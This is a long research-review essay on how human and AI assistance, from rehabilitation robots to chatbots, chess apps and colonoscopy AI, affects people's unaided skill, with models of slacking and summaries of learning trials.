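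Chatbots may make people give up sooner by getting them used to instant answers. If so, a slower chatbot should do less harm. Morris and Maes varied the wait for AI feedback and found that a 60-second delay did not significantly change how long people worked, but it led them to write more complex code. This is only indirect evidence, because they delayed feedback on people's work, not answers, and never took the help away. Yu and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how much effort a task takes without AI. This could have the same effect as impatience, because people who expect a problem to be hard have a reason to skip it before they start.

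People who copy answers practise less, so they may skip problems because they can't solve them, even if their motivation hasn't changed. This explanation fits Liu's fraction experiments well. The control group had worked through many similar problems, and one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem. Practice seems less likely to explain the reading results, since people rarely become better readers in 10 minutes. But the questions followed a few repeated patterns, and answering five of them without help may have taught people how to spot the right option.

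Tiredness is unlikely to be the cause, because the control group had done more of the work themselves and still skipped less. Disappointment at losing the chatbot is harder to rule out. The control group also lost a sidebar in the second and third experiments, but it contained only old solutions or general tips, so losing it would hardly have disappointed them.

Feelings of ownership may matter too. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that AI had written for them, especially if they had low general self-efficacy. People who felt more ownership were more likely to start acting on their goals. Unlike the ratings in Wu's and Lee and Yin's experiments, this result links a feeling to later behaviour. But people who already cared about a goal would probably both feel that it was theirs and act on it, so ownership may not have caused the action.

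Missing practice is the simplest explanation for the fractions results, and it could account for both the wrong answers and the skipping. Contrast better explains the boredom and dissatisfaction in the writing experiments, because people already knew how to write an email and had little skill to gain from practice. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having everyone solve the same practice problems alone, then giving only some people a chatbot for a different task before the test. If those people still skipped more test problems, missing practice could not be the reason. Asking everyone how confident they were just before the test would show whether self-efficacy had changed before they gave up.

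## Why constant physical assistance can weaken learning

In physical training, people can go through every movement and still miss practice because a machine supplies part of the force. After a stroke, for example, a robot may help a patient lift an arm or take a step. Experienced therapists try to give only as much help as the patient needs to complete the movement, and engineers have tried to build robots that do the same. One obstacle is that people tend to reduce their own effort when a machine keeps their errors small. Rehabilitation researchers call this slacking, and it seems to happen automatically.

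### A model of slacking

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, described how a person and a robot each adjust their force from one step to the next while walking. The person's equation is

*u*(i+1) = *f*ₕ × *u*(i) − *g*ₕ × *e*(i)

Here *u* is the force from the person's muscles on step *i*, and *e* is the error, or how far the step's height was from normal. The retention factor, *f*ₕ, is the share of the last step's force that the person keeps, and *g*ₕ sets how strongly they correct an error. Because *f*ₕ is below 1, a person who makes no error pushes a little less on the next step. This saves effort and does little harm when the person walks alone, because errors soon return and make them push harder again. When a robot prevents the errors, the person's force can keep falling.

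The robot's equation has the same form, with one extra term:

*R*(i+1) = *f*ᵣ × *R*(i) − *g*ᵣ × *K* × *e*(i) + *c*ᵣ × (*f*ₕ × *I*(i) − *I*(i+1))

*R* is the robot's force, *K* is the stiffness of the leg, and *I* is the force of the impairment the person must overcome. The last term, scaled by *c*ᵣ, limits the error when the impairment first appears.

Emken and colleagues derived this equation by choosing the robot's force to minimise

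½ × (next error)² + ½ × *λ* × (robot's next force)²

where *λ* is the price of the robot's help. The best force is the one at which pushing slightly harder would cost as much as it saved, which gives

robot's next force = −(next error) / (*λ* × *K*)

The robot then needs a prediction of the next error, and this depends on the person. For a given error on the last step, a stronger push from the robot means that the person's own force must have differed by the same amount in the opposite direction. The person will keep a share *f*ₕ of that force. Putting this prediction into the formula and solving for the robot's next force gives its retention factor:

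*f*ᵣ = *f*ₕ / (*λ* × *K*² + 1)

If the robot is penalized at all for helping, the denominator is greater than 1, so *f*ᵣ must be smaller than *f*ₕ. This means the robot must reduce its force faster than the person does. For *f*ᵣ to be larger, *λ* would have to be negative, which would reward the robot for pushing.

A separate condition keeps errors from growing with every step:

|*f*ᵣ + *f*ₕ − *g*ₕ/*K* − *g*ᵣ| < 1

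A robot can meet this stability condition and still withdraw too slowly. The patient then walks steadily, but mostly because of the robot.

### What happens when the factors are swapped

If there are no errors for 20 steps, a retention factor of 0.90 leaves 12% of the original force (0.90²⁰), while a factor of 0.95 leaves 36%. If the person and the robot start with equal forces and one has each factor, the one with the higher factor supplies three-quarters of the force that remains.

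In practice, errors return as the forces fall, and both the person and the robot respond. In a simplified version of the model, with invented numbers and without the robot's extra term, an impairment pushes the leg off course with 100 units of force. Each unit that nobody cancels causes one unit of error, and the person and the robot each correct errors with a strength of 0.1. Each one's force settles where the correction balances the decay, at 0.1 × error / (1 − retention factor). This is twice the error for a retention factor of 0.95 and equal to the error for 0.90.

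| | Person's force with the robot | Robot's force | Remaining error | Person's force if they had practised alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 0.95, robot 0.90 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 67 |
| Person 0.90, robot 0.95 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

The error during practice is 25 in both rows, so a therapist watching the patient's steps would see no difference. If the robot stops, the error rises to 50 in the first row and 75 in the second. Because of the robot's help, the first person has developed 25% less force than they would have alone, and the second person 50% less.

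### The walking experiment

Emken and colleagues tested the model on ten healthy adults on a treadmill. A robot attached to the left lower leg pushed it upwards during each forward swing, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight, so that people stepped too high. Over tens of steps, they learned to counteract the push. To measure this learning, the researchers switched the push off without warning. People who expected it still pushed down, and the more they had learned, the larger the resulting error, called an aftereffect.

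Participants then faced the same push while the robot also helped by pulling the leg down. The help made their first errors much smaller, and it decreased as they learned. But it never reached zero, because everyone's steps vary a little and the robot responded to each deviation. The researchers therefore had the robot ignore errors within a person's normal range, so its force decayed by the factor *f*ᵣ while the person walked normally. Help then fell to zero for all ten people, returning briefly after unusual steps. Their aftereffects did not differ significantly from those after practice without help.

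For the main test, four of the ten participants walked with *f*ᵣ set to 0.90, above the average human factor of 0.76 from earlier measurements. The robot ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push for these four people. Their aftereffects were significantly smaller than after unaided practice, which showed that they had learned much less.

The result supports the model's prediction but does not show where the boundary is. With the researchers' settings and the average leg stiffness, the formula gives an *f*ᵣ of about 0.40 in the other conditions, so they compared a very fast withdrawal with a slow one. People's own factors also varied widely (standard deviation 0.21), and the researchers set the robot by the average instead of measuring each person, so 0.90 may not have been too high for some of the four. Slacking is also hard to separate from missing practice here, because a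 robot that cancels the whole push leaves the person nothing to learn.

Emken and colleagues point out that even well-adjusted help can slow learning, because people face a task's full difficulty only gradually. In earlier work, they sped up learning by briefly making errors larger. They therefore recommend assistance mainly for tasks where large errors are dangerous or discouraging.

### The guidance hypothesis

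Constant help may deprive learners of information as well as encourage slacking. According to the guidance hypothesis, guidance improves performance during practice but removes the errors that learners would use to correct themselves, so they come to rely on it and do worse once it stops. *Promoting Motor Variability During Robotic Assistance Enhances Motor Learning of Dynamic Tasks* (Özen, Buetler and Marchal-Crespo, 2021) traces the idea to a 1992 paper by the psychologists Richard Schmidt and Robert Bjork. If the hypothesis is right, even someone trying their hardest will learn little from a robot that moves their hand along the correct path.

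Researchers have applied the same reasoning to feedback, such as a display that constantly shows learners how they are doing, but the evidence is mixed. *Comparison Between the Effects of Continuous and non-Continuous Visual Feedback* (Habenicht and Kirchner, 2025) cites one study in which people learned arm movements better with less feedback, and another in which people balanced better after practising with continuous feedback. Aiming assistance in games raises a similar question, because a game that corrects a player's shot can hide how far off the aim was. *Does Helping Hurt?* (Gutwin, Vicencio-Moreira and Mandryk, 2016) examines this assistance and skill development in a first-person shooter.

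Özen and colleagues compared fixed guidance with a more flexible kind. Forty healthy adults held the handle of a robot and swung a virtual pendulum so that its ball hit a target every second. They could feel the pendulum's pull through the handle. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each of four groups:

- Fixed guidance calculated one path to each target and pulled the hand along it.
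- Flexible guidance recalculated the path 80 times a second, used as little force as it could, and gave people more freedom while the target was far away.
- Ball assistance nudged the virtual ball instead of the hand.
- The control group had no help.

All three kinds of help raised scores during practice, and ball assistance raised them most. One to three days later, without help, all four groups hit the targets more accurately than they had at the start. The groups did not differ significantly, so even fixed guidance did no detectable harm on this measure.

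The groups did differ in how well they controlled the pendulum. A pendulum left alone swings at its natural rhythm, but hitting irregular targets requires breaking that rhythm. Only the flexible-guidance group learned to do this, and by the later test they had improved significantly more than the control and fixed-guidance groups. People who controlled the rhythm better tended to score higher, but the flexible-guidance group's advantage was too small to show in the scores. It also did not clearly carry over to a new task, balancing the pendulum upside down.

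Ball assistance applied the smallest forces to people's hands and gave them the best scores during practice, but they did not learn to control the rhythm. Özen and colleagues suggest that the assistance made it hard to feel how the pendulum really behaved. If so, gentle help can hold back learning when it changes how the task feels.

### Support that carries the arm

Even help that doesn't correct errors can impair learning. In *Towards functional robotic training* (Özen, Buetler and Marchal-Crespo, 2022), 40 healthy adults tried to turn a virtual pendulum upside down and keep it there, using a robot worn on the arm. For half of them, the robot carried the full weight of the arm during practice. Half of each group could also feel the pendulum's forces. Everyone practised for 24 rounds of 30 seconds, then took tests without support immediately afterwards and one to three days later.

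The researchers expected arm support to improve learning by reducing fatigue and letting people concentrate on the pendulum. The support reduced physical effort, and people moved their arms up and down more freely, but it did not significantly change their scores during practice. At the later test, people who had practised with support had improved less than those who had practised without it, and were worse at moving the handle ahead of the swinging ball, which is how a person gets the pendulum to rise. Feeling the pendulum's forces, by contrast, improved learning.

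The guidance hypothesis does not easily explain this result, because the support left people free to make mistakes. Özen and colleagues suggest that people relied on the support, which made their arm feel weightless, and failed to learn the muscle commands they needed for the test without it. The support may also have made them overshoot, because they were used to lifting their arm's full weight.

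Supporting the arm's full weight may have been too much help for healthy people. Earlier studies found that arm support improved learning in stroke patients and in children with cerebral palsy. Patients who cannot lift an arm alone get more practice with support, even if they learn less from each movement.

### Help that changes only the picture

A game can help players without touching them by showing a better movement than the one they made, as the virtual-reality stretching prototype does. In *Visual assistance may impede sensorimotor learning during gamified rehabilitation exercises*, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of help with 24 healthy adults who steered a virtual plane through gates by turning their wrists. For half of them, the game constantly drew the plane towards the ideal path. The pull grew stronger as the plane strayed further from the path and as it neared a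 gate. The other half steered freely until they reached an invisible barrier around the path.

Huang and colleagues tested whether players became better at sensing and controlling their wrist position. Before and after 20 to 30 minutes of play, players judged which of two wrist movements was larger and tried to reproduce a 10-degree bend. The researchers expected the barrier to do less harm because the plane usually moved exactly as the player steered it. Neither group showed any motor learning.

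This does not show that the visual help prevented learning, because nobody played without it. The game itself may have been a poor way to train the wrist. Other researchers have found that short training can improve healthy people's sense of position, which gives some reason to suspect the assistance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they should have included an unassisted group. They also had fewer than the 128 participants their own calculation called for, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement or a difference between the groups.

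### Help from the other hand

People may slack less when they have to produce the help themselves. In *Evaluating self-assistance during functional reach with a passive hydrostatic exoskeleton*, Manczurowsky, Mayne and colleagues (2025) connected two motorless gloves with tubes of water and air, so that opening one hand helped to open the other. Twenty healthy, right-handed adults reached for a cylinder with their left hand and lifted it as fast as they could, while electrical stimulation made that hand close. Only ten of them could use their right hand to help.

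The people who could help themselves were slow in their first two attempts, but then improved faster than the others. They also failed to grasp the object slightly more often, in about one attempt in 20. After 80 attempts, the researchers took away the right glove. Performance did not drop, and by the end of the next 20 attempts both groups were equally fast.

Self-assistance improved people's unaided skill, but no more than practising without help did. The evidence that they improved faster is somewhat fragile, because the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out failed attempts instead of estimating values for them. The final test took place in the same session, so it cannot show how much either group retained.

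Muscle recordings showed that people kept helping themselves by about the same amount throughout practice, but they did not become dependent on that help. Manczurowsky and colleagues suggest that the brain can predict help it has generated itself, and so can still learn how the other hand responds. Self-assistance also takes effort, whereas a motor can do the work for the person. The researchers did not compare the gloves with a motorised device, but they cite an earlier experiment on elbow movements in which people slacked less when they powered the help themselves.

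### What the learner still has to do

The experiments differ in how much of the unaided task people had to perform during practice.

| Type of help | What people still had to do | Unaided result, compared with practice without that help |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot that ignored small errors | Counteract the full push by the end | About the same |
| Walking robot that withdrew slowly | Counteract little of the push | Worse |
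| Fixed guidance | Move with the robot along its path | Same score, no better control of the pendulum |
| Flexible guidance | Find their own path, with corrections | Same score, better control of the pendulum |
| Arm-weight support | Control the pendulum with a weightless arm | Worse |
| Self-assistance | Produce all the force with their own two hands | About the same |

In these results, people seem to learn despite assistance when they must still work out the right movement and can feel its effect. The walking robot met this condition by withdrawing its help until people faced the whole push alone, and flexible guidance met it by leaving people room to choose how to move. The amount of help does not explain the results by itself. Ball assistance used very little force but did not teach people to control the pendulum, while self-assistance continued at full strength and did not make people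 dependent on it.

This explanation is tentative because it combines different tasks and most of the groups had only ten people. With groups that small, a result of "about the same" could miss a useful gain or a moderate loss. The best kind of help also depends on the learner. Özen and colleagues note that in earlier research, guidance along a set path helped less skilled people learn simple tasks but held back more skilled people and those learning more complex tasks.

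### Slacking without a judgement of credit

The person's force decays when the error is small, whether they credit the robot or themselves, because the equation for the person has no term for that belief. According to the model, a patient who knows exactly how much the robot is lifting will slack as much as one who takes all the credit. Emken and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that rigid assistance could lead the spinal cord to stop contributing effort and stop learning, which would not depend on the patient's beliefs about credit either.

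The arm-support experiment is consistent with this. Support reduced learning without significantly changing people's sense of agency or their motivation. But agency ratings during practice averaged 1.7 on a scale from −3 to 3, and interest and effort ratings were also high, so Özen and colleagues warn that there may have been too little room for a difference to appear.

In the 2021 experiment, people whose sense of agency rose more during practice tended to improve their scores more, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.26) and not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.59 with flexible guidance, but that group had only ten people, and a few of them largely produced the result. Even if the link is real, learning may have increased the sense of agency, since people who controlled the pendulum better could predict its movements more accurately and the robot interfered with them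 less.

Correcting people's beliefs about how much of the work they did may therefore not be enough to prevent slacking. Someone who learns that the robot did 60% of the work can lower their estimate of their own strength and still push less on the next step, because the last one went well. People can presumably resist this for a while by deliberately trying harder, but none of these experiments tested whether they do so when told about the help. By 2007, engineers were developing displays for the Lokomat, a robot that moves patients' legs on a treadmill, to show patients how much they were contributing. Such a display might reduce slacking if it also set a target for the patient's own force, because falling short of the target would then be an error to correct.

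## When AI help raises or lowers unaided skill

Unlike a rehabilitation robot, which can only push or pull, a chatbot can explain. It can do a student's practice for her, but it can also show her a method she would not have found alone. In some trials of AI help, unaided skill fell, while in others it rose or did not change.

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who built computer tutors for school mathematics, used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of when a tutor should give information and when it should hold it back. A student who gets too little help can spend an hour on wrong approaches and learn almost nothing from them, while one who gets too much never practises the step she will need to do in the exam.

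Cognitive load theory suggests why AI help can raise or lower unaided skill. It divides the mental effort of learning into three parts: the difficulty of the material, the extra work that poor presentation causes, and the effort of fitting new knowledge into long-term memory. Good help removes the extra work and leaves the learner the effort that builds memory. In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) apply the theory to chatbots and warn that a chatbot can remove both, because a learner who receives a finished answer has no reason to stop and think.

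The best amount of help falls as people learn. A beginner who has to search for a method has little attention left for understanding it, so a worked solution can teach her more than another attempt. Someone who already knows the method gains little from reading it again and loses practice time. In 2003, Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect, because teaching methods that helped beginners sometimes made more experienced learners do worse.

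A chatbot that waits for requests leaves the learner to decide when to get help. She has to judge whether she is stuck or just slow, which is hard for a beginner.

### Practising with answers or with hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared two chatbots with ordinary study at a high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took a closed-book exam on similar problems.

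Some classes practised with GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was given the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, and offered hints instead of answers. The rest had only their notes and textbook. The school had assigned students to classes at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
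|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The chatbot groups' scores are the control group's average plus the researchers' estimated effect. The researchers report the exam loss with GPT Base as 17% of the control group's low average. That is about 5 points out of 100, or a fifth of a standard deviation, with a range of about 1 to 10 points within the margin of error. The estimate for GPT Tutor ranges from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2. Hints therefore prevented the harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice scores still learned no more than students with a textbook.

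The students misjudged how the AI had affected their performance. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that users of GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less, while users of GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

GPT Base also made many mistakes. When the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Wrong answers could have misled students, so the researchers checked whether students did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem that GPT Base often got wrong. They found little sign of this and concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch". Students most often asked it for the answer.

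By the paper's own estimates, GPT Base's mistakes may account for a third of the harm, more than that conclusion suggests. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which could be chance. The estimated effects of its logical errors (42% of answers) and arithmetic errors (8%) bring the total to about 5.5 points. Newer models rarely make such mistakes in school mathematics, so using them would remove that part of the harm but not the copying. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the correct answers and in giving hints instead of them, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the hints.

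Adults with years of experience can also learn less with AI help when the material is new to them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

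The AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. The AI group learned less even though everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

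| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

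The 12 people who asked for explanations scored about as well as the group without AI, but they chose to ask, so they may have been more motivated or better programmers to begin with. The researchers also paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible, so handing the work to the AI was a sensible way to follow the instructions.

The students and programmers in these trials learned less from practice than they would have if they hadn't been given answers, as Liu and colleagues also found with fractions. Neither trial shows that people lost a skill they already had. The distinction matters because more practice can make up for slow learning, but losing an established skill would be a risk for people who finished their training long ago.

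### A button that reveals the best move

*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a trial that tested what happens when learners can decide when to get an answer. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited more than 200 chess club members for 12 weeks of training on an app. Everyone played against a chess engine set to their level. At important moments, the app told players that a best move existed, without naming it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and why. Half of the players also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

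INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players who received only automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who also had a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30%. The button users did better in the training games at first. They pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the difference persisted in tests weeks after the training ended.

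Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games completed, this would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, so missed games might explain somewhat less than half of the gap. Many players said that pressing the button made training less rewarding. "I want to think for myself, not use the button," one told the researchers.

The rest of the gap probably came from what players did within each game. Both groups saw best moves, but players without the button saw them only after choosing a move themselves. Pressing the button hurt learning on positions that were hard for the player but within reach. It made little difference on very easy or very hard positions, which fits the assistance dilemma, since a player has little to gain from struggling with either. Players chose when to press the button, so this finding about difficulty is less secure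 than the overall comparison.

Stronger players overused the button as much as beginners. The button did less harm to players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but they still learned less than similar players without it. The trial shows that the button made the training worse, but it cannot show whether the automatic tips were better than no AI, because every group had AI. It also cannot separate the effect of having control from the effect of seeing answers early, because the button provided both, so a button that gave only hints might have done no harm.

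Other evidence suggests that people choose the wrong moments to consult AI. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure, although feedback on failures was associated with better later play and feedback on successes with worse later play.

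In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers have more reason to ask, so part of this difference may have existed before anyone used AI.

### Gains that lasted without AI

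Copying AI output can teach people a skill when the output is a good example. In 2025, Benjamin Lira, Angela Duckworth and colleagues reported that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters alone than people who had practised without it, despite putting in less effort. The advantage remained a day later. People who only saw an AI-written letter, without being able to edit it, improved about as much as those who had used the tool, which suggests that people learned from the example.

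A cover letter is unusually easy to learn from an example because its whole structure is visible on the page, and a reader can reuse it for the next job. The answer to a combinatorics problem shows much less of the reasoning that produced it. People who lose confidence when they see a good example, as some of Park's essay writers did, may still learn from it.

Help with mathematics has also raised unaided scores when researchers designed it as instruction. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people across four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those who received no help improved by 1.85%. Gains were larger with ChatGPT's help than with help written by human tutors, but the difference was not statistically significant. With three conditions and four areas,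 there were about 23 people in each combination, too few to establish that the two sources of help are equally good.

Benefits in classrooms have been smaller. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (2025) tested interactive GPT-4 sessions in place of ordinary English homework for some of the students in four high-school classes. These students liked the sessions better than ordinary homework and learned at least as much as the others, and one group learned significantly more.

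A trial in Taiwan by Angel Chung, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave every student the same AI tutor for learning Python and varied only the order of the practice problems. Students whose problems adapted to their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam than students with a fixed sequence, the researchers told the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. The Hechinger Report notes that the students had volunteered, and that beginners gained more than those who already knew some Python. The trial shows that AI can improve practice by keeping problems at a suitable level of difficulty, without doing any of the work for students. Because every student had the tutor, the trial does not show whether having one is better than having none.

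*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites an older example from chess, in which training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Someone playing against a computer has to find every move alone, while the training app had a button that found moves for its users.

### Skill at work after AI arrives

The best-known evidence of loss in established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

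This was an observational study, so nobody assigned some doctors to use AI and others to work without it over the same period. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes. Patients in the later period might have had fewer adenomas to find, or doctors might have been busier. A group of similar doctors who never used AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Even if AI was the cause, the figures cannot show whether doctors had become less able to recognise adenomas or were searching less carefully because they were used to AI's help. Doctors could correct careless searching much faster than a loss of skill.

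Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found the opposite pattern in customer support in a 2025 study. The company's AI assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. It raised productivity most among newer and less skilled agents. When the assistant was unavailable during software outages, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it, as Yao reports. They had apparently learned from the suggestions.

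Support agents get faster with experience, so this finding depends on how well the researchers allowed for ordinary improvement. Faster chats are also not always better. But unlike the classroom trials, the outages provide a test of unaided work on the job, when agents had no time to prepare.

The two studies involve very different jobs. An agent can remember an explanation or phrase from a suggested reply and use it with the next customer. A mark on a screen shows a doctor where to look this time but doesn't help much in learning how to find the next adenoma. The doctors were also already skilled, so they could learn less from the AI and had more skill to lose.

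Some people may gain from a tool while colleagues in the same job do not. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them wrote either poor or good drafts. The researchers suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

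Short-term use can also leave unaided skill unchanged. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance while they had it but produced no detectable gain or loss afterwards.

### What separates gains from losses

| Study | Who controlled the help | What the help gave | Learners | When they worked without AI | Unaided result |
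|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Learner | Answers, often wrong | School students reviewing a topic | Same session | Worse than with a textbook |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Learner, within limits | Hints | School students reviewing a topic | Same session | About the same as with a textbook |
| Chess players with the button | Learner | Best moves before an attempt | Club players of all levels | After 12 weeks, and weeks later | Smaller gain than with automatic tips alone |
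| Shen and Tamkin | Learner | Code and explanations | Programmers new to the library | Straight afterwards | Worse than without AI |
| Lira and colleagues | Learner | Example letters | Adults | Straight afterwards and a day later | Better than practice alone |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | System suggested, agent decided | Suggested replies | New and experienced agents | During outages | Faster than before AI |
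| Budzyń and colleagues | System | Help in spotting adenomas | Practising doctors | In the period after AI arrived | Worse than before AI |

Whether people controlled the help they got does not fully explain these results. Learners who could ask for anything did worse in three of the trials, but the writers in Lira's study could do the same and did better. The colonoscopy system gave help without being asked, and unaided detection still fell. Freedom to ask seems to do harm mainly because many learners use it to get answers before they have tried.

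The difference between answers and hints explains more, but answers can also teach if they display the skill itself, as a letter does, or if they follow a real attempt, as in the chess app's feedback. Hints do not guarantee a gain, since GPT Tutor's users ended up level with the textbook group. The effect on skill probably depends on whether learners still have to produce what they will be tested on. This matches the results with robots, where people learned if they still had to work out the movement.

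The effect of starting skill is less clear. Beginners gained most from the adaptive problems in Taiwan and from the support assistant, which is consistent with the expertise reversal effect. But senior lawyers gained more than juniors, perhaps because they could judge an AI draft and notice its strengths. In the chess trial, skill made no clear difference. Beginners may gain most when a system chooses and limits the help, and experts when they have to evaluate finished work.

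Most of the trials tested people within minutes or hours, which is too soon to say much about lasting learning. The few longer tests do not suggest that the losses disappear. The chess players' gap persisted for weeks, and *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who had studied new material with AI remembered less of it weeks later.

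### When dependence is a harm

A loss of unaided skill matters only if the person has some use for the skill. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from overdependence, which it defines as using AI "more frequently than necessary" in place of one's own judgement and learning. How much help is necessary depends on the person's goal, which this definition does not specify. Someone paying a bill needs only the right total, but a student who wants to pass an exam needs to do the calculation herself.

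Some people use an aid permanently and can do more because of it. *Promoting Self-Efficacy Through an Effective Human-Powered Nonvisual Smartphone Task Assistant* (Rodrigues, Santos and colleagues, 2021) tested such an aid with 16 blind people. Sighted volunteers first recorded how to do tasks in ordinary apps, such as ordering a meal or downloading an episode of a series. The assistant turned each recording into spoken steps, adjusted them to what was on the blind user's screen, and helped the user recover from mistakes, but it never pressed anything itself.

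Participants completed 72.9% of tasks with the assistant and 10.4% without it. Twelve of the 16 could not finish any task alone, and half finished all three tasks with help. Their average self-efficacy score for using a smartphone was 91.3 after the session with the assistant and 78.8 after the one without it. The order of the sessions varied, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

Some of the difficulty the assistant removed was not useful practice. Some buttons in the apps had no labels that a screen reader could read aloud, and struggling with them mostly teaches people that the app is badly made. The assistant made tasks accessible, but users still chose the tasks and carried out each step. Rodrigues and colleagues did not test whether people could repeat the tasks without the assistant, so some of the extra confidence may depend on keeping it. That is no more troubling than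 a short-sighted driver's confidence depending on glasses, as long as the person can keep the assistant.

**Will the person need to act alone?** The statistics student will, because her exam allows no chatbot. A doctor will whenever the AI is unavailable, and her patients may be harmed if she misses something. A programmer who needs an unfamiliar library for one afternoon may never use it again, and loses little by having AI write the code. Expecting to work alone may also change how people use AI. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site and looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI replace practice.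 People who knew they would face a test without AI may also have practised differently. Yao could not observe AI use directly, so both explanations remain open.

Someone who always has access to AI still needs skill if she is responsible for its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who unknowingly submitted a brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying because the largest gap was in finding errors, the skill a programmer needs to supervise AI-written code. Even a welcome aid can fail people who cannot check it. In one of the smartphone tasks, two buttons had the same name, and the assistant's sound cue was not enough to steer people away from the wrong one. They could not see the screen, so they had no easy way to catch the mistake. Users who cannot check a system need a more reliable one or another person they can ask.

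An adult may reasonably decide to give up a skill to save time, as many people have with long division. But that choice counts for little if the person doesn't know what they are losing, and Bastani's students did not know that they had learned less. Knowing is not always enough either. The chess players understood that the button would hurt their play, but they pressed it more every week. Each press was voluntary, yet the players who regretted pressing it would probably have preferred to train without it. Asking people beforehand how much help they want, and making it slightly awkward to exceed that amount, would respect their choice better than giving them unlimited answers or none.

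The three questions can have different answers for the same person. A junior lawyer may freely choose to draft with AI and always have access to it, but she still needs enough skill to notice an invented case. Her clients have not agreed to let that skill decline in exchange for AI help, so her consent does not show that her dependence is harmless.

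## Reducing help as skill grows

People who will later have to work alone can still benefit from a lot of help at the start. A designer can then reduce that help step by step as they practise or improve, which researchers call fading. The idea grew out of research on how adults teach young children. In 1976, David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described a tutor who helped children aged 3 to 5 build a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. They called such help scaffolding and defined it as a process that lets a novice "solve a problem, carry out a task or achieve a goal" that would otherwise be out of reach.

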